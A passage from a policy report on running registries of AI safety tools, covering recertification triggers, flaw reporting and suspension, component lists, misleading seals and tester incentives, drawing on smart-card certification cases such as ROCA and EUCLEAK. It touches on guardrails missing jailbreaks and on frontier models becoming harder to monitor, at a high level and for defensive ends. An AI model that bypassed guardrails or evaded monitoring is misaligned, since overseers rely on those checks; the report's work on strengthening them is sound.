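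The difficulty is finding out about the release. For open-source tools, a program can monitor the code repository, as the Inspect Evals Register could do with its pinned versions. But the provider of a cloud guardrail can change it without telling anyone. A registry can require providers to report changes, and can check for unreported ones by running the same 200 prompts through the guardrail each week and comparing the verdicts, replacing the prompts from time to time. A sudden change in the verdicts would be a reason to run a full test, whether or not the provider has reported a change.

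A new underlying model is a separate trigger for recertification because the vendor's own software may not have changed. Many guardrails consist of instructions to a language model that another company supplies. In the BELLS-O comparison, GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than the older GPT-5.2, so a vendor that switched to the newer model could have made its product worse at that task. The CMVP's rule for modules that depend on other modules suits this case. When the supplier withdraws or replaces the tested model, every listing that depends on it should become Historical until someone tests the new combination.

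The model that a tool protects or monitors can matter in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a tool that worked with last year's model may miss more with this year's, even if the tool itself has not changed.

A new class of attack affects every guardrail on the list. A registry that can run 100 tests a month would need three months to retest 300 tools, with no capacity left for new releases. It can respond faster by testing only the new attack. A set of 300 prompts that use the new technique and 300 harmless ones in the same style is enough to reveal a serious weakness. On the first day, the operator can add a line to each listing saying that nobody has yet tested the tool against this attack. This takes little work, and buyers learn of the gap while it is most dangerous.

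Somebody has to decide when an attack is new enough to justify a round of tests. The registry would soon run out of money if it ran one for every rephrased jailbreak, but a committee of vendors might never approve one. One workable rule is to try each new attack on a small sample of listed tools and start a full round only if their catch rates fall by more than an agreed amount, such as ten percentage points.

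A registry needs fixed expiry dates as well as triggers, because triggers work only if someone notices the event. A vendor may fail to report a change. An abandoned tool has no new releases to set off a release trigger, though it may need retesting more than any other. (The Scorecard's Maintained check can help find these tools.) An expiry date takes effect even if nobody is paying attention, and buyers can read it without knowing the product's history. The AI Verify Foundation already limits its testing firms' accreditation to 12 months, and a similar limit would be a reasonable starting point for guardrails.

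Evaluation tools need different triggers. A benchmark with a pinned version does not drift like a cloud service, but it can become less informative. Model developers may train on its questions, or the best models may all score near the maximum. If another company's model grades the answers and is then retired, new scores can become impossible to compare with old ones. The benchmark's developer then has to grade a sample of old answers with the new judge and report how often the two judges agree. A registry could ask about each of these changes once a year and mark the benchmark Historical if nobody replies.

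A registry with limited testing capacity can combine fixed dates and triggers. Suppose the registry of 300 tools can run 50 automatic tests a month. Fully testing each tool once a year takes 25 of them. The other 25 can't cover all 100 monthly releases, but they are enough if only one release in four changes how a tool detects harm. The registry should not rely on vendors to identify those releases, because a vendor that is satisfied with its current result has a reason to call every change minor. Instead, the registry can select them using the short comparison of 200 verdicts. Releases with almost unchanged verdicts can keep the old result, with a note that the registry checked them only briefly, and the others go to the front of the queue.

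## What happens when a listed tool proves flawed

A flaw can come to light at any time between tests, and someone has to report it. The operator then has to confirm it, work out which versions and dependent products it affects, warn users, and suspend, correct or withdraw the listing. In the best-documented case from security certification, a warning went out months before the flaw became public, but a country with 750,000 affected identity cards could not tell from the warning that they were affected.

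### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

ROCA is a weakness in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. To make a key pair, a chip picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Infineon's software found its primes with a shortcut called "Fast Prime", which left enough of a pattern for an attacker to recover the private key from the public one without physical access to the chip. According to Reuters' *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (2017), Infineon said that Fast Prime had official certification and that the certification process had revealed no mathematical weakness.

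The researchers who found the flaw told Infineon privately so that large users could prepare before publication. Card vendors were supposed to warn their customers, and EU countries also exchanged confidential memos about incidents. One memo, which Janovsky and colleagues later compared with the public certificates, came from an affected Austrian e-health provider and went to every EU member. It was dated 20 June 2017. It listed two vulnerable products, both versions of the CardOS card operating system, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA keys. It identified the company that had assembled the platform, not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's cards ran a different operating system, so nothing in the memo obviously applied to them.

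By this account, the Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards. But ERR News' *Ratas* reports that Andreas Lehmann, whose company represented the card maker Gemalto in Estonia, wrote on LinkedIn that he had told two Estonian agencies about it on 15 June. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas replied that the contract required a written, digitally signed notice, and that the state had received none. Both could be right if Lehmann gave an informal warning just before the summer holidays and nobody followed it up.

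The US National Vulnerability Database entry was also misleading. It at first described the flaw as affecting only security chips in computers, and listed mostly laptops, although the large majority of Infineon's smart cards had it too.

### Tracing a flaw through certificates

Certificates often cite one another, because a company that builds a card on a certified chip can reuse the chip's evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues used these references to see whether the June memo could have led someone to the Estonian cards:

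1. They started with the certificates for the two CardOS products.
2. Those certificates cited two others, both for an Infineon chip called the M7892 with version 1.02.013 of the RSA library.
3. More than 100 certificates cited the M7892, but the Estonian one did not, because Estonia's cards used another Infineon chip with the same library.
4. They therefore had to look for every chip with that version of the library and follow the references from all of them. This search did find the Estonian certificate.

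The last step depends on someone realising that the flaw is in the library and not in one chip. The researchers acknowledge that their search was easier because they already knew the answer. Still, the memo mentioned the library, and public certificates gave its version number, so an expert could have done the same search in June.

Following references can also flag products that are safe. The researchers' program, sec-certs, linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that cited them. Some of the products covered by those 119 may never use the flawed function, and a certificate may cite another only because the other covers an older version of the same product.

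Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, separated these kinds of reference for 5,394 certified products. The most-used component was an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, and 77 other products relied on it directly or indirectly. The researchers also checked by hand the references to the most-used component in each of 14 smaller groups of connected products. In 69% of cases, the referring product contained the whole component, so a critical flaw would probably have spread to it. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check.

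This kind of tracing works mainly for smart cards. About 62% of them build on another certified product, compared with less than 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. An operating system contains far more code than a smart card, but little of that code is separately certified. AI safety tools have a similar problem, since the models and libraries inside them are seldom listed separately.

Withdrawing a component's certificate does not remove the component from other products either. After the certificate of a component in active use was archived, some active certificate continued to depend on it for more than a year on average. National bodies also certified 14 products whose components' certificates were already archived. In one case, they archived four certificates after someone found a vulnerability, and quickly issued new ones. A certificate issued later for an electronic passport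 application still cited the compromised components. The researchers suspect either an error in the documents or a flaw discovered after the evaluation but before the certificate was issued. An operator can avoid the second problem by rechecking a tool's components on the day it lists the tool.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's cryptographic library contained another flaw that took even longer to find. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed that the duration of one step in creating a digital signature varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker could hold a probe near the chip for a few minutes, record its electromagnetic emissions and calculate the private key later. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in. An attacker who had the private key could then clone the device.

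The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the most demanding levels, some of them after ROCA. Laboratories can reuse earlier results for components that have not changed, so probably not all of these evaluations were new attempts to break the code. A registry that counts how often a tool has passed should therefore also count how many of the tests were new.

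The certification history after the discovery is only partly public. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI, Germany's information security agency, issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with corrected software and was still analysing other products. Asked how customers would find out, the agency said that manufacturers who use certified products inform their own customers where necessary. Some did, including Swissbit, the maker of another login device, whose *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) told users that firmware before version 3.35.0 was vulnerable. But customers may not be told if any company along the way does not know what is in its product or decides that a warning is unnecessary.

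Confirming an electromagnetic (EM) side-channel flaw takes rare skills. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group took on a request to reproduce such an attack. Registries of AI tools can confirm flaws more easily, since an operator can check most reported ways past a guardrail by sending the guardrail some prompts.

### Fixes that outsiders cannot check

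Under Common Criteria, a vendor can make small changes to a certified product through a "maintenance update", without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues looked for products with a vulnerability that became public after certification but before such an update, and read the 25 updates they found. All 25 included some analysis of vulnerabilities, but three situations worried the researchers:

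- One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product. The feature was off by default, and the vendor changed the instructions so that it would stay off.
- Another vendor used an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product received its certificate.
- Several vendors argued that a vulnerability lay outside the evaluated part of the product. Their reasons were in an impact analysis that nobody outside the process could read.

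Turning a feature off can be a sensible remedy if administrators read the instructions. The arguments about scope may also have been correct, but a buyer has no way to tell whether such an argument is sound or just convenient for the vendor. The sample is too small and selective to show how often any of this happens, but it gives an AI registry a good reason to publish the analysis whenever a vendor claims that a reported flaw does not count.

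The reasons for early withdrawals are just as hard to find. The researchers identified 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year and could match only two to a known vulnerability. They suspect that most of the others ended for unrelated reasons, but the public records do not include those reasons.

### Duties to monitor, suspend and revoke

The EU's version of Common Criteria, known as EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and sets out in unusual detail how certificate holders must handle vulnerabilities (EUR-Lex, 2025). A holder must publish a way to report vulnerabilities, monitor its product's known dependencies, and record and analyse every potential vulnerability. If other certified products build on its own, it must also warn the holders of those certificates, as Estonia needed in 2017.

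If the kind of attacker the certificate covers could exploit the flaw, the holder must propose a remedy. If no remedy exists, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. The time allowed for analysing a vulnerability must be "appropriate" to how serious and exploitable it is, with no fixed number of days. For other failures to meet the requirements, the holder has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. If the holder doesn't, the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate.

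A suspension normally lasts up to 42 days, and a national authority can extend it to a year in total. The certificate stays valid during that time, but the holder must tell purchasers about the suspension and the reasons for it, except for details that would create a security risk. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, shows on its website whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year, which they choose by risk. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked in five years at the 4% rate.

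The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) tightened the rules on repairs. It treats a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability as a major one that requires re-evaluation, so a maintenance update alone should no longer be enough. When new threats lead to a reassessment that an unchanged product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, but it may issue another with a different scope. Vendors could therefore still respond to a flaw by shrinking the certified part of the product, a practice that *Chain of trust* criticises. ENISA must now publish the Security Target with each certificate, so buyers can at least compare what the old and new certificates cover.

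The CMVP leaves more to the judgement of its staff. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the American and Canadian authorities investigate a reported flaw together with the laboratory. They then revoke the validation, add a warning to the entry or do nothing. They may also tell the laboratory's accreditor that the laboratory may have missed something. A vendor that finds a problem itself must report it and include a schedule for correcting it. The authorities take that openness into account and may leave the module on the active list until the corrected version is ready.

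Once the CMVP has accepted a repaired module, the vulnerable version normally loses its validation. NIST sensibly advises vendors to deal with a known risk quickly and seek expedited validation afterwards. But until the repaired version is validated, a buyer who relies on the list alone would choose the vulnerable one. An AI registry should put a warning on the flawed version as soon as it confirms the flaw, even if no replacement has passed its tests.

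The choice of status also affects decisions by other organizations. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the US Election Assistance Commission told voting system makers that it would consider Historical encryption modules case by case but would not accept Revoked ones.

### Flaws without a vulnerability number

Most of these procedures assume that a flaw has an identifier, usually a CVE number, which links a description of the flaw to particular versions of a product. This works for a coding error in a guardrail, such as one that lets an outsider read customers' messages, but it works badly when the guardrail fails to recognise some kind of harm. In that case no single line of code is wrong, and every guardrail misses something. Patel notes that a machine-learning component's behaviour is a learned function and that people discover its typical failures instead of checking them against a specification.

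Even in ordinary security, a whole class of products can be largely missing from the vulnerability database, as smart cards are. A registry should therefore give each confirmed flaw its own number rather than wait for someone else to do so.

A registry also needs a rule for what counts as a flaw. A missed prompt is not necessarily new information if the listing already gives a catch rate of 94%. The imaginary filter Sieve caught 1,128 of 1,200 direct requests in its test. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 requests were about counterfeit medicines, and Sieve caught only 36 of them. It would have caught 1,092 of the other 1,140, or 96%, and the overall rate would not have shown the weakness. A customer who sells medicines online would rightly call a 60% catch rate a flaw, even though the published figure was correct.

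A tool can reasonably be called flawed if it does clearly worse on an identifiable kind of input than its listing leads a buyer to expect. The operator has to confirm this with new prompts, because people who report a problem send the prompts that got through. If Sieve catches 60 of 100 new requests about counterfeit medicines, its true rate for that category is probably between 50% and 70%, well below 94%. The operator should also test harmless questions about medicines, since a vendor could appear to fix the problem by blocking the whole subject.

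### What a component list should contain

Several guardrails may rely on the same language model. If the model fails to recognise a kind of harm, all of them may miss it, though to different extents, because each guardrail gives the model its own instructions. A flaw in one guardrail is therefore a reason to test the others that use the same model, but it doesn't prove that they are flawed too.

To find those products, the operator needs a list of what each tool contains. Patel recommends such a list for certified devices, and Janovsky and colleagues point out that vendors probably already have one, because certification requires them to watch for vulnerabilities in their components. For a guardrail, the list must include more than software libraries.

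| Component | What the vendor states | Example of a flaw that could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Supplier, name and exact version | The model does not recognise threats in a certain dialect |
| Training data | Collections used to train or adjust the filter | The data contain no attacks hidden in documents |
| Text processing | Software that decodes, divides or shortens the input | The filter reads only the beginning of a long message |
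| Instructions and threshold | Version, with a hash if the text is secret | The wording leads the model to ignore quoted text |
| Outside services | Supplier and function | A translation service changes the meaning of a request |
| Software libraries | Names and versions | An attacker can crash the filter |

ROCA shows why the model's name is not enough to identify which tools share a flaw. The Estonian card used the same library as the products in the memo, but a different chip. Similarly, two guardrails with different models might miss the same attacks because they share training data.

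Vendors may object that a public list helps competitors and attackers. The concern about attackers is reasonable, because someone who can defeat a widely used component can attack every product that contains it. The operator can keep sensitive entries confidential and still use them to decide whom to warn. But it should publish at least the name and version of each tool's main model, so that buyers don't choose two guardrails as independent layers of protection when both depend on the same model.

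### A minimum process

A registry first needs a public address where researchers and competitors, as well as customers, can report flaws. The report form should ask for the tool's version and settings, the date, the inputs and the tool's verdicts. The registry should require vendors to promise not to take action against people who test their tools in good faith.

The deadlines below are a starting point. The 30-day deadline for a remedy comes from EUCC's limit for failures other than vulnerabilities, and the shorter deadlines reflect how quickly an operator can test a guardrail.

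| Deadline | What the operator does | What the listing shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 working days after a report | Acknowledges it and tries a few new prompts | "Under review" if the tool fails this check |
| 14 days after the report | Runs a larger test, asks the vendor to comment, and finds other versions and tools with the same component | The outcome, or a reason for the delay |
| Same day as confirmation | Warns subscribers and the vendors of related tools | Affected versions, type of input and measured rate |
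| 30 days after confirmation | Receives a fix or workaround from the vendor and schedules a retest | "Corrected" after a successful retest, otherwise "suspended" |
| 90 days after confirmation | Decides whether a suspended tool can return | "Withdrawn" if the flaw remains and makes the tool unfit for its main purpose |

Not every confirmed flaw should lead to suspension. If Sieve is weak only on counterfeit medicines, the operator can publish the lower rate and leave the listing in place, much as the CMVP can add a warning to an entry. The operator should suspend the listing at once if the tool fails at its main function, and withdraw it if the vendor supplied false evidence.

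The operator should keep every change visible. Sieve's history might record a review on 4 March, a confirmed flaw in version 3.2.1 on 15 March, and the listing of version 3.2.2 on 2 April after that version caught 93 of 100 new requests. A withdrawn tool's page should stay online with the reason for the withdrawal, because people who still use the tool will look there. If a laboratory's mistake let the flaw through, the operator should also review that laboratory's other results, as EUCC requires.

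To avoid the mistakes of the June 2017 memo, each notice to subscribers should name the product, the affected versions, the faulty component and its maker, and the function that fails, and say what users can do for now. It should describe the type of attack but leave out working prompts, at least until a fix is available. The sec-certs website already emails subscribers when the data on a certificate change, and Janovsky and colleagues suggest an automatic status check like the one for websites' security certificates. A company's software could then query the registry every day and raise an alarm when a tool's status changes. For serious flaws, the operator should also ask a named contact at each subscriber to confirm receipt, which would have settled the argument between Ratas and Lehmann.

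### The case against instant delisting

If an operator removed a tool after every report, the reporting process would be easy to abuse. A competitor could report a rival's tool the week before a large contract, citing made-up verdicts or prompts selected from thousands of attempts. Honest reporters also make mistakes, such as testing an old version or using a setting the vendor advises against.

Removing a tool can do harm even when the report of a flaw is correct. Estonia could not simply switch off its ID cards in 2017. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that some systems accepted nothing else, and that a shutdown would probably have pushed services towards less secure substitutes. Roche similarly advises that using a YubiKey affected by EUCLEAK is still safer than using none for protection against phishing. A company whose guardrail misses one kind of request is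 usually better off keeping the guardrail while looking for a replacement.

Silence during an investigation leaves users exposed. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, from RIA, the Estonian agency responsible for state information systems, argues that managing this kind of risk requires involving the public and the media. A temporary "under review" status is a reasonable compromise. It lets the operator tell users which function is in doubt while making clear that there is no conclusion yet.

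This status can also hurt a vendor, so a report alone should not trigger it. The operator could first write 20 new prompts of the reported kind and start a review only if Sieve misses at least five. If Sieve's true catch rate for that kind is 94%, it will miss that many only about 0.6% of the time, so 100 baseless reports would on average trigger less than one review. If the true rate is 60%, the check will detect the problem about 95% of the time. For jailbreaks, where Sieve's listed catch rate is only 71%, the threshold would have to be higher. Reporters should also have to identify themselves to the operator, though not to the public, so that it can recognise repeat false reporters.

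Malicious code is the exception, because using it may be worse than having no guardrail. If someone shows that a release contains code that steals data, the operator should suspend that version before investigating. A false report of this kind is also easier to disprove, since the operator can compare the file with the one it tested. After suspending a version, the operator has to warn other lists that copied the entry, since they may otherwise miss the suspension, as Libraries.io missed most of PyPI's removals.

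## How listings mislead buyers, and how strict vetting should be

A registry that handles every flaw promptly can still mislead buyers about the tools that remain on it. A listing creates false assurance when it makes buyers more confident in a tool than the evidence justifies. This can happen even when everyone involved tells the truth.

### How a finding shrinks to one word

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software and audits, accurately announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its tools into the catalogue. But the announcement introduces its list of five with the words "The approved tools include". The company may have meant only that the OECD had approved the entries. Readers could easily think it had approved the tools themselves, and the announcement omits the OECD's disclaimer that it neither vets nor endorses them. Two of the five are audits that Holistic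 AI carries out itself, and it describes one of these as "fully independent and impartial". Readers may conclude that an intergovernmental body has confirmed the auditor's impartiality, when the OECD has only published a description of the audit.

Results from much stricter schemes lose their detail in the same way. The IBM 4758, the module whose software let attackers extract a bank's keys, had a top-level certificate for its hardware. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, write that most of IBM's customers did not know the certificate covered only the hardware, and that IBM did little to tell them, though they cite no survey. They also recall that Oracle, which had chosen Common Criteria for several products, advertised its products as "unbreakable" after 2001. People soon found vulnerabilities in them, but senior staff still considered the campaign a huge success for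 sales.

Disclaimers do little to stop listings from misleading buyers, partly because they usually don't appear next to the claim. A buyer sees a seal on a checkout page or a logo in a sales presentation, but the operator explains the limits of what it means on its own website.

Purchasing rules can reduce certification to a yes-or-no question. Patel writes that in the United States, products must be certified against an official profile before they can be sold for national security systems. If a rule requires only that a product have a certificate, the purchasing officer doesn't have to check that the certificate covers the functions the agency will use.

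A certificate can affect people who had no part in the purchase. According to Murdoch and colleagues, when customers dispute a card payment, banks ask courts to treat the card system's certification as evidence against the customers, and often withhold the certification report. But certifying a design does not establish that a particular shop or bank installed and ran the equipment properly. A 1970 US defence report already distinguished between certifying a design and certifying an installation. A company sued over its chatbot could use a guardrail's listing much as banks use these certificates.

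### The TRUSTe privacy seal

The best numbers on false assurance come from a study of TRUSTe, which has sold privacy seals to websites since 1997. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. One program entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the messages each address received. Another installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman, who discloses that he is on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared the ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and its competitor BBBOnLine for about half a million of the most visited sites.

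| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This could be because companies that buy seals tend to have complicated sites, with more forms and downloads that can fail a test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with such features. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. The model's coefficients imply that certified sites in this group were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Most certified sites were trustworthy in both comparisons, but the seal did not help visitors identify them.

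TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first published them. It replied that 12% of applicants failed on average, that every certified site had to make changes before certification, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on the member list only because of a database error. One such error among 50 sites would hardly change the result.

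The objection about SiteAdvisor is more serious, because the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal data and to offer a choice. A site could qualify and still flood its users with email. One member, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a single test address received 485 emails a week. So the study doesn't establish that TRUSTe broke its own rules. Edelman answers that visitors treated the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. This is plausible, but the study did not survey visitors.

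The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, later accused TRUSTe of skipping yearly reviews it had promised. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe's published requirements said every member had to be recertified each year, but it carried out no annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors who clicked on a seal to verify it reached a TRUSTe page with a validity date, but the date did not prove that anyone had reviewed the site.

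TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive called the problems isolated. In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibits the company from misrepresenting its certification process. TRUSTe also had to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 per missed review. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that advocacy groups called this far too low, and that the FTC replied that it reflected a significant part of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. Other certifiers have little reason to do their reviews if the penalty for skipping them is less than the fees they collected.

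### Why a lenient seal attracts the wrong applicants

Edelman blames adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants, as when sick people are the most eager to buy life insurance. Anderson and Fuloria retell the standard example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 used cars for sale, of which 50 are good and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are bad and worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves mostly bad cars, and the price falls towards $1,000.

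A certificate is supposed to solve this by letting owners of good cars prove their quality. For that to work, it has to be harder for the seller of a bad product to get than for the seller of a good one. Filling in a form and paying a fee is equally easy for both, and the seller of the bad product may gain more from the certificate, because a company with a good reputation hardly needs one. A good guardrail passes a test on unseen prompts as it is, while the maker of a poor one has to improve it first.

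Edelman uses probability theory to show that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. According to the table, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these rates would therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman suggests that such a seal survives because some users learn slowly and others never do. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, so the seal began with a good reputation that later members could exploit. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy. (This is lower than the 5.4% in the table, apparently because it includes less visited sites.) The trend is only approximate, because Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour. An AI registry that opens with a dozen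 famous companies could likewise gain a good reputation that less trustworthy members later exploit.

Adverse selection is one possible explanation, but sites may also have become careless once they had the seal. Drivers of Volvos, which have a reputation for safety, have had more accidents than average. Anderson and Fuloria point out that bad drivers may choose Volvos, or that Volvo drivers may feel safer and drive faster. A comparison of sites at one time cannot separate adverse selection from carelessness. Stricter entry checks would keep out bad applicants, but a registry also needs unannounced retests to catch members that get worse.

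BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate. Chance alone would give three or fewer about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that strictness worked. The detailed evaluations also kept the scheme small. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it then closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

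A registry of AI safety tools can check itself for adverse selection by running a random sample of its listed guardrails, and a sample of unlisted ones, on the same new prompts. If the listed guardrails do no better, buyers should not treat a listing as a sign of quality.

### Who pays the tester

Certifiers have a financial reason to be lenient. Edelman (2006) observed that they earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant down. TRUSTe, for example, charged up to $7,999 a year. A registry can reduce this incentive by charging the same fee whether a tool passes or fails, but a tester that wants the vendor's business next year still has a reason to be lenient.

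The incentive is stronger when vendors also choose the tester, as they do in Common Criteria and the CMVP. Murdoch and colleagues argue that a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to British school-leaving exams, where competing companies sell the exams and schools choose the ones they think are easiest.

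Under these schemes, governments license the laboratories and review their reports, and a laboratory that passes bad products could lose its licence. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had. This alone proves little, since the threat might be deterring bad evaluations, but Anderson and Fuloria describe a case in which a government had reason not to act. In the late 1990s, Britain thought a French proposal for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, was insecure. The French had a British laboratory evaluate a profile that suited their industry. Britain could challenge the result only by undermining confidence in its own licensing scheme, and it let the matter go.

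Random assignment takes the choice of tester away from the vendor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of it in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The state already had safeguards like those of a laboratory scheme. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests some auditors never took them.

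The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution.

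The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than the arguments about laboratories. Repeating a test to check the first result should also be easier for guardrails, because pollution varies from day to day, while a second laboratory can send the same prompts to the same version of a guardrail and expect nearly the same verdicts.

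A registry that tests 300 tools a year could charge each vendor a flat fee, choose the laboratory for each test at random, and have a second laboratory repeat 60 of the tests. It would have to exclude laboratories that sell competing products, as one of Singapore's accredited firms appears to do, so in a small market it may have few laboratories to choose from.

Anderson and Fuloria prefer instead to let buyers drive certification where the buyers bear the losses. They discuss industrial control systems, whose owners lose a lot of money if a saboteur stops production. Shell, for example, agreed to push for one private certifier's tests in its purchasing requirements. For guardrails, this would work best if the buyer also suffers when the guardrail fails. A company that mainly wants a document to show its insurer may be as happy with a lenient test as the vendor is.

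| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, to a laboratory it chooses | Common Criteria, CMVP | Laboratories can expand with demand | Leniency wins business |
| The vendor, to the certifier | TRUSTe | The scheme funds itself | Strictness reduces income |
| The government, which does the testing | The US "Orange Book" scheme that preceded Common Criteria | Testers don't depend on vendors | Evaluations often took two to three years |
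| Insurers | Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test fire doors and similar products | The payer bears the losses | It needs an organised group of payers |
| A central pool, to an assigned tester | The Gujarat experiment | Vendors cannot shop for a result | The operator must set fees and check the work |

### The dispute over strictness

Better incentives make a test more honest, but people also disagree about how much testing a registry should require in the first place.

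The best argument for open directories is that people in a young field need to find tools before anyone can collect much evidence about them. The UK government counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market alone. It also cites a 2021 survey in which many firms had avoided Common Criteria security certification because of the cost, and approval took six months to a year on average. Requiring similar certification before listing a tool would hurt small developers most. A researcher's test for harmful answers in Swahili might be the only one of its kind, and a buyer who needs it is better off finding it untested than not finding it.

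Supporters of strict validation argue that if buyers rely on a list whatever its disclaimer says, the operator has to make the list reliable. Kaye and Dixon warn that unchecked AI governance tools can create false confidence, and they want organisations that publish collections to act as gatekeepers, with reviews, audits and controls on conflicts of interest. Central testing also saves money. If 200 buyers each pay $20,000 for the same basic test, they spend $4 million on something the registry could have published for $20,000, though each would still have to try the tool on its own traffic. The people harmed when a guardrail fails have usually never seen the list or accepted its disclaimer.

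The case against formal certification, at least for now, is that nobody has settled what a good result is. The UK government writes that certifying assurance processes "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist", and that a certified process is hard to update as practice improves. American standards for high-security locks, for example, required them to resist picking for a set time, but not "bumping", in which someone taps a specially cut key with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open by bumping or similar techniques. Guardrails certified with a fixed jailbreak test could likewise be easy to bypass with methods the test leaves out. Anderson and Fuloria add that an established scheme can go on imposing costs long after people regard it as a failure.

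These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case against certification applies mainly to pass-or-fail verdicts. A laboratory can report that a filter caught 568 of 800 jailbreaks without any agreement on how many it should catch. The case for open listing is weakest once a purchasing office requires staff to buy from the list. The harder problem is that a directory's operator doesn't control whether buyers treat it as a list of approved products, since vendors write their own advertisements and purchasing offices write their own rules. An operator that can't afford tests should at least forbid vendors to use the word "approved" and tell purchasing offices not to use the directory as a list of permitted products.

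### The UK's choice

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance services: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

The government chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature to vet processes or firms. Process standards were new and few firms had adopted them, and assurance firms often combine several processes to suit each client. Their services also vary so much that general requirements for accrediting firms would be hard to write. Even for individuals, the government thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature.

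In June 2026, ministers announced a consortium to do the preparatory work. BCS, the professional institute for IT, leads the consortium, whose members include the national accreditation service, the national standards body and the National Physical Laboratory. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework among the tasks for the first year. The consortium is also to work out what information assessors need from the companies they assess.

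By September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on all of these was under way. The National Physical Laboratory was also leading a new Centre for AI Measurement, meant to help trustworthy assurance tools reach the market faster. An £11 million innovation fund was due to open in spring 2026, but techUK was still planning to discuss the fund's priorities "as it opens for applications", which suggests a delay.

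Starting with people is a reasonable choice for a market in services, but it leaves the tools untested. A well-trained auditor will still get a faulty result from a faulty fairness package. The measurement centre is closer to what a registry needs, because buyers can't compare two tools whose makers measured different things. Singapore has already begun to accredit testing firms, which should help show whether the UK was right to think accreditation premature.
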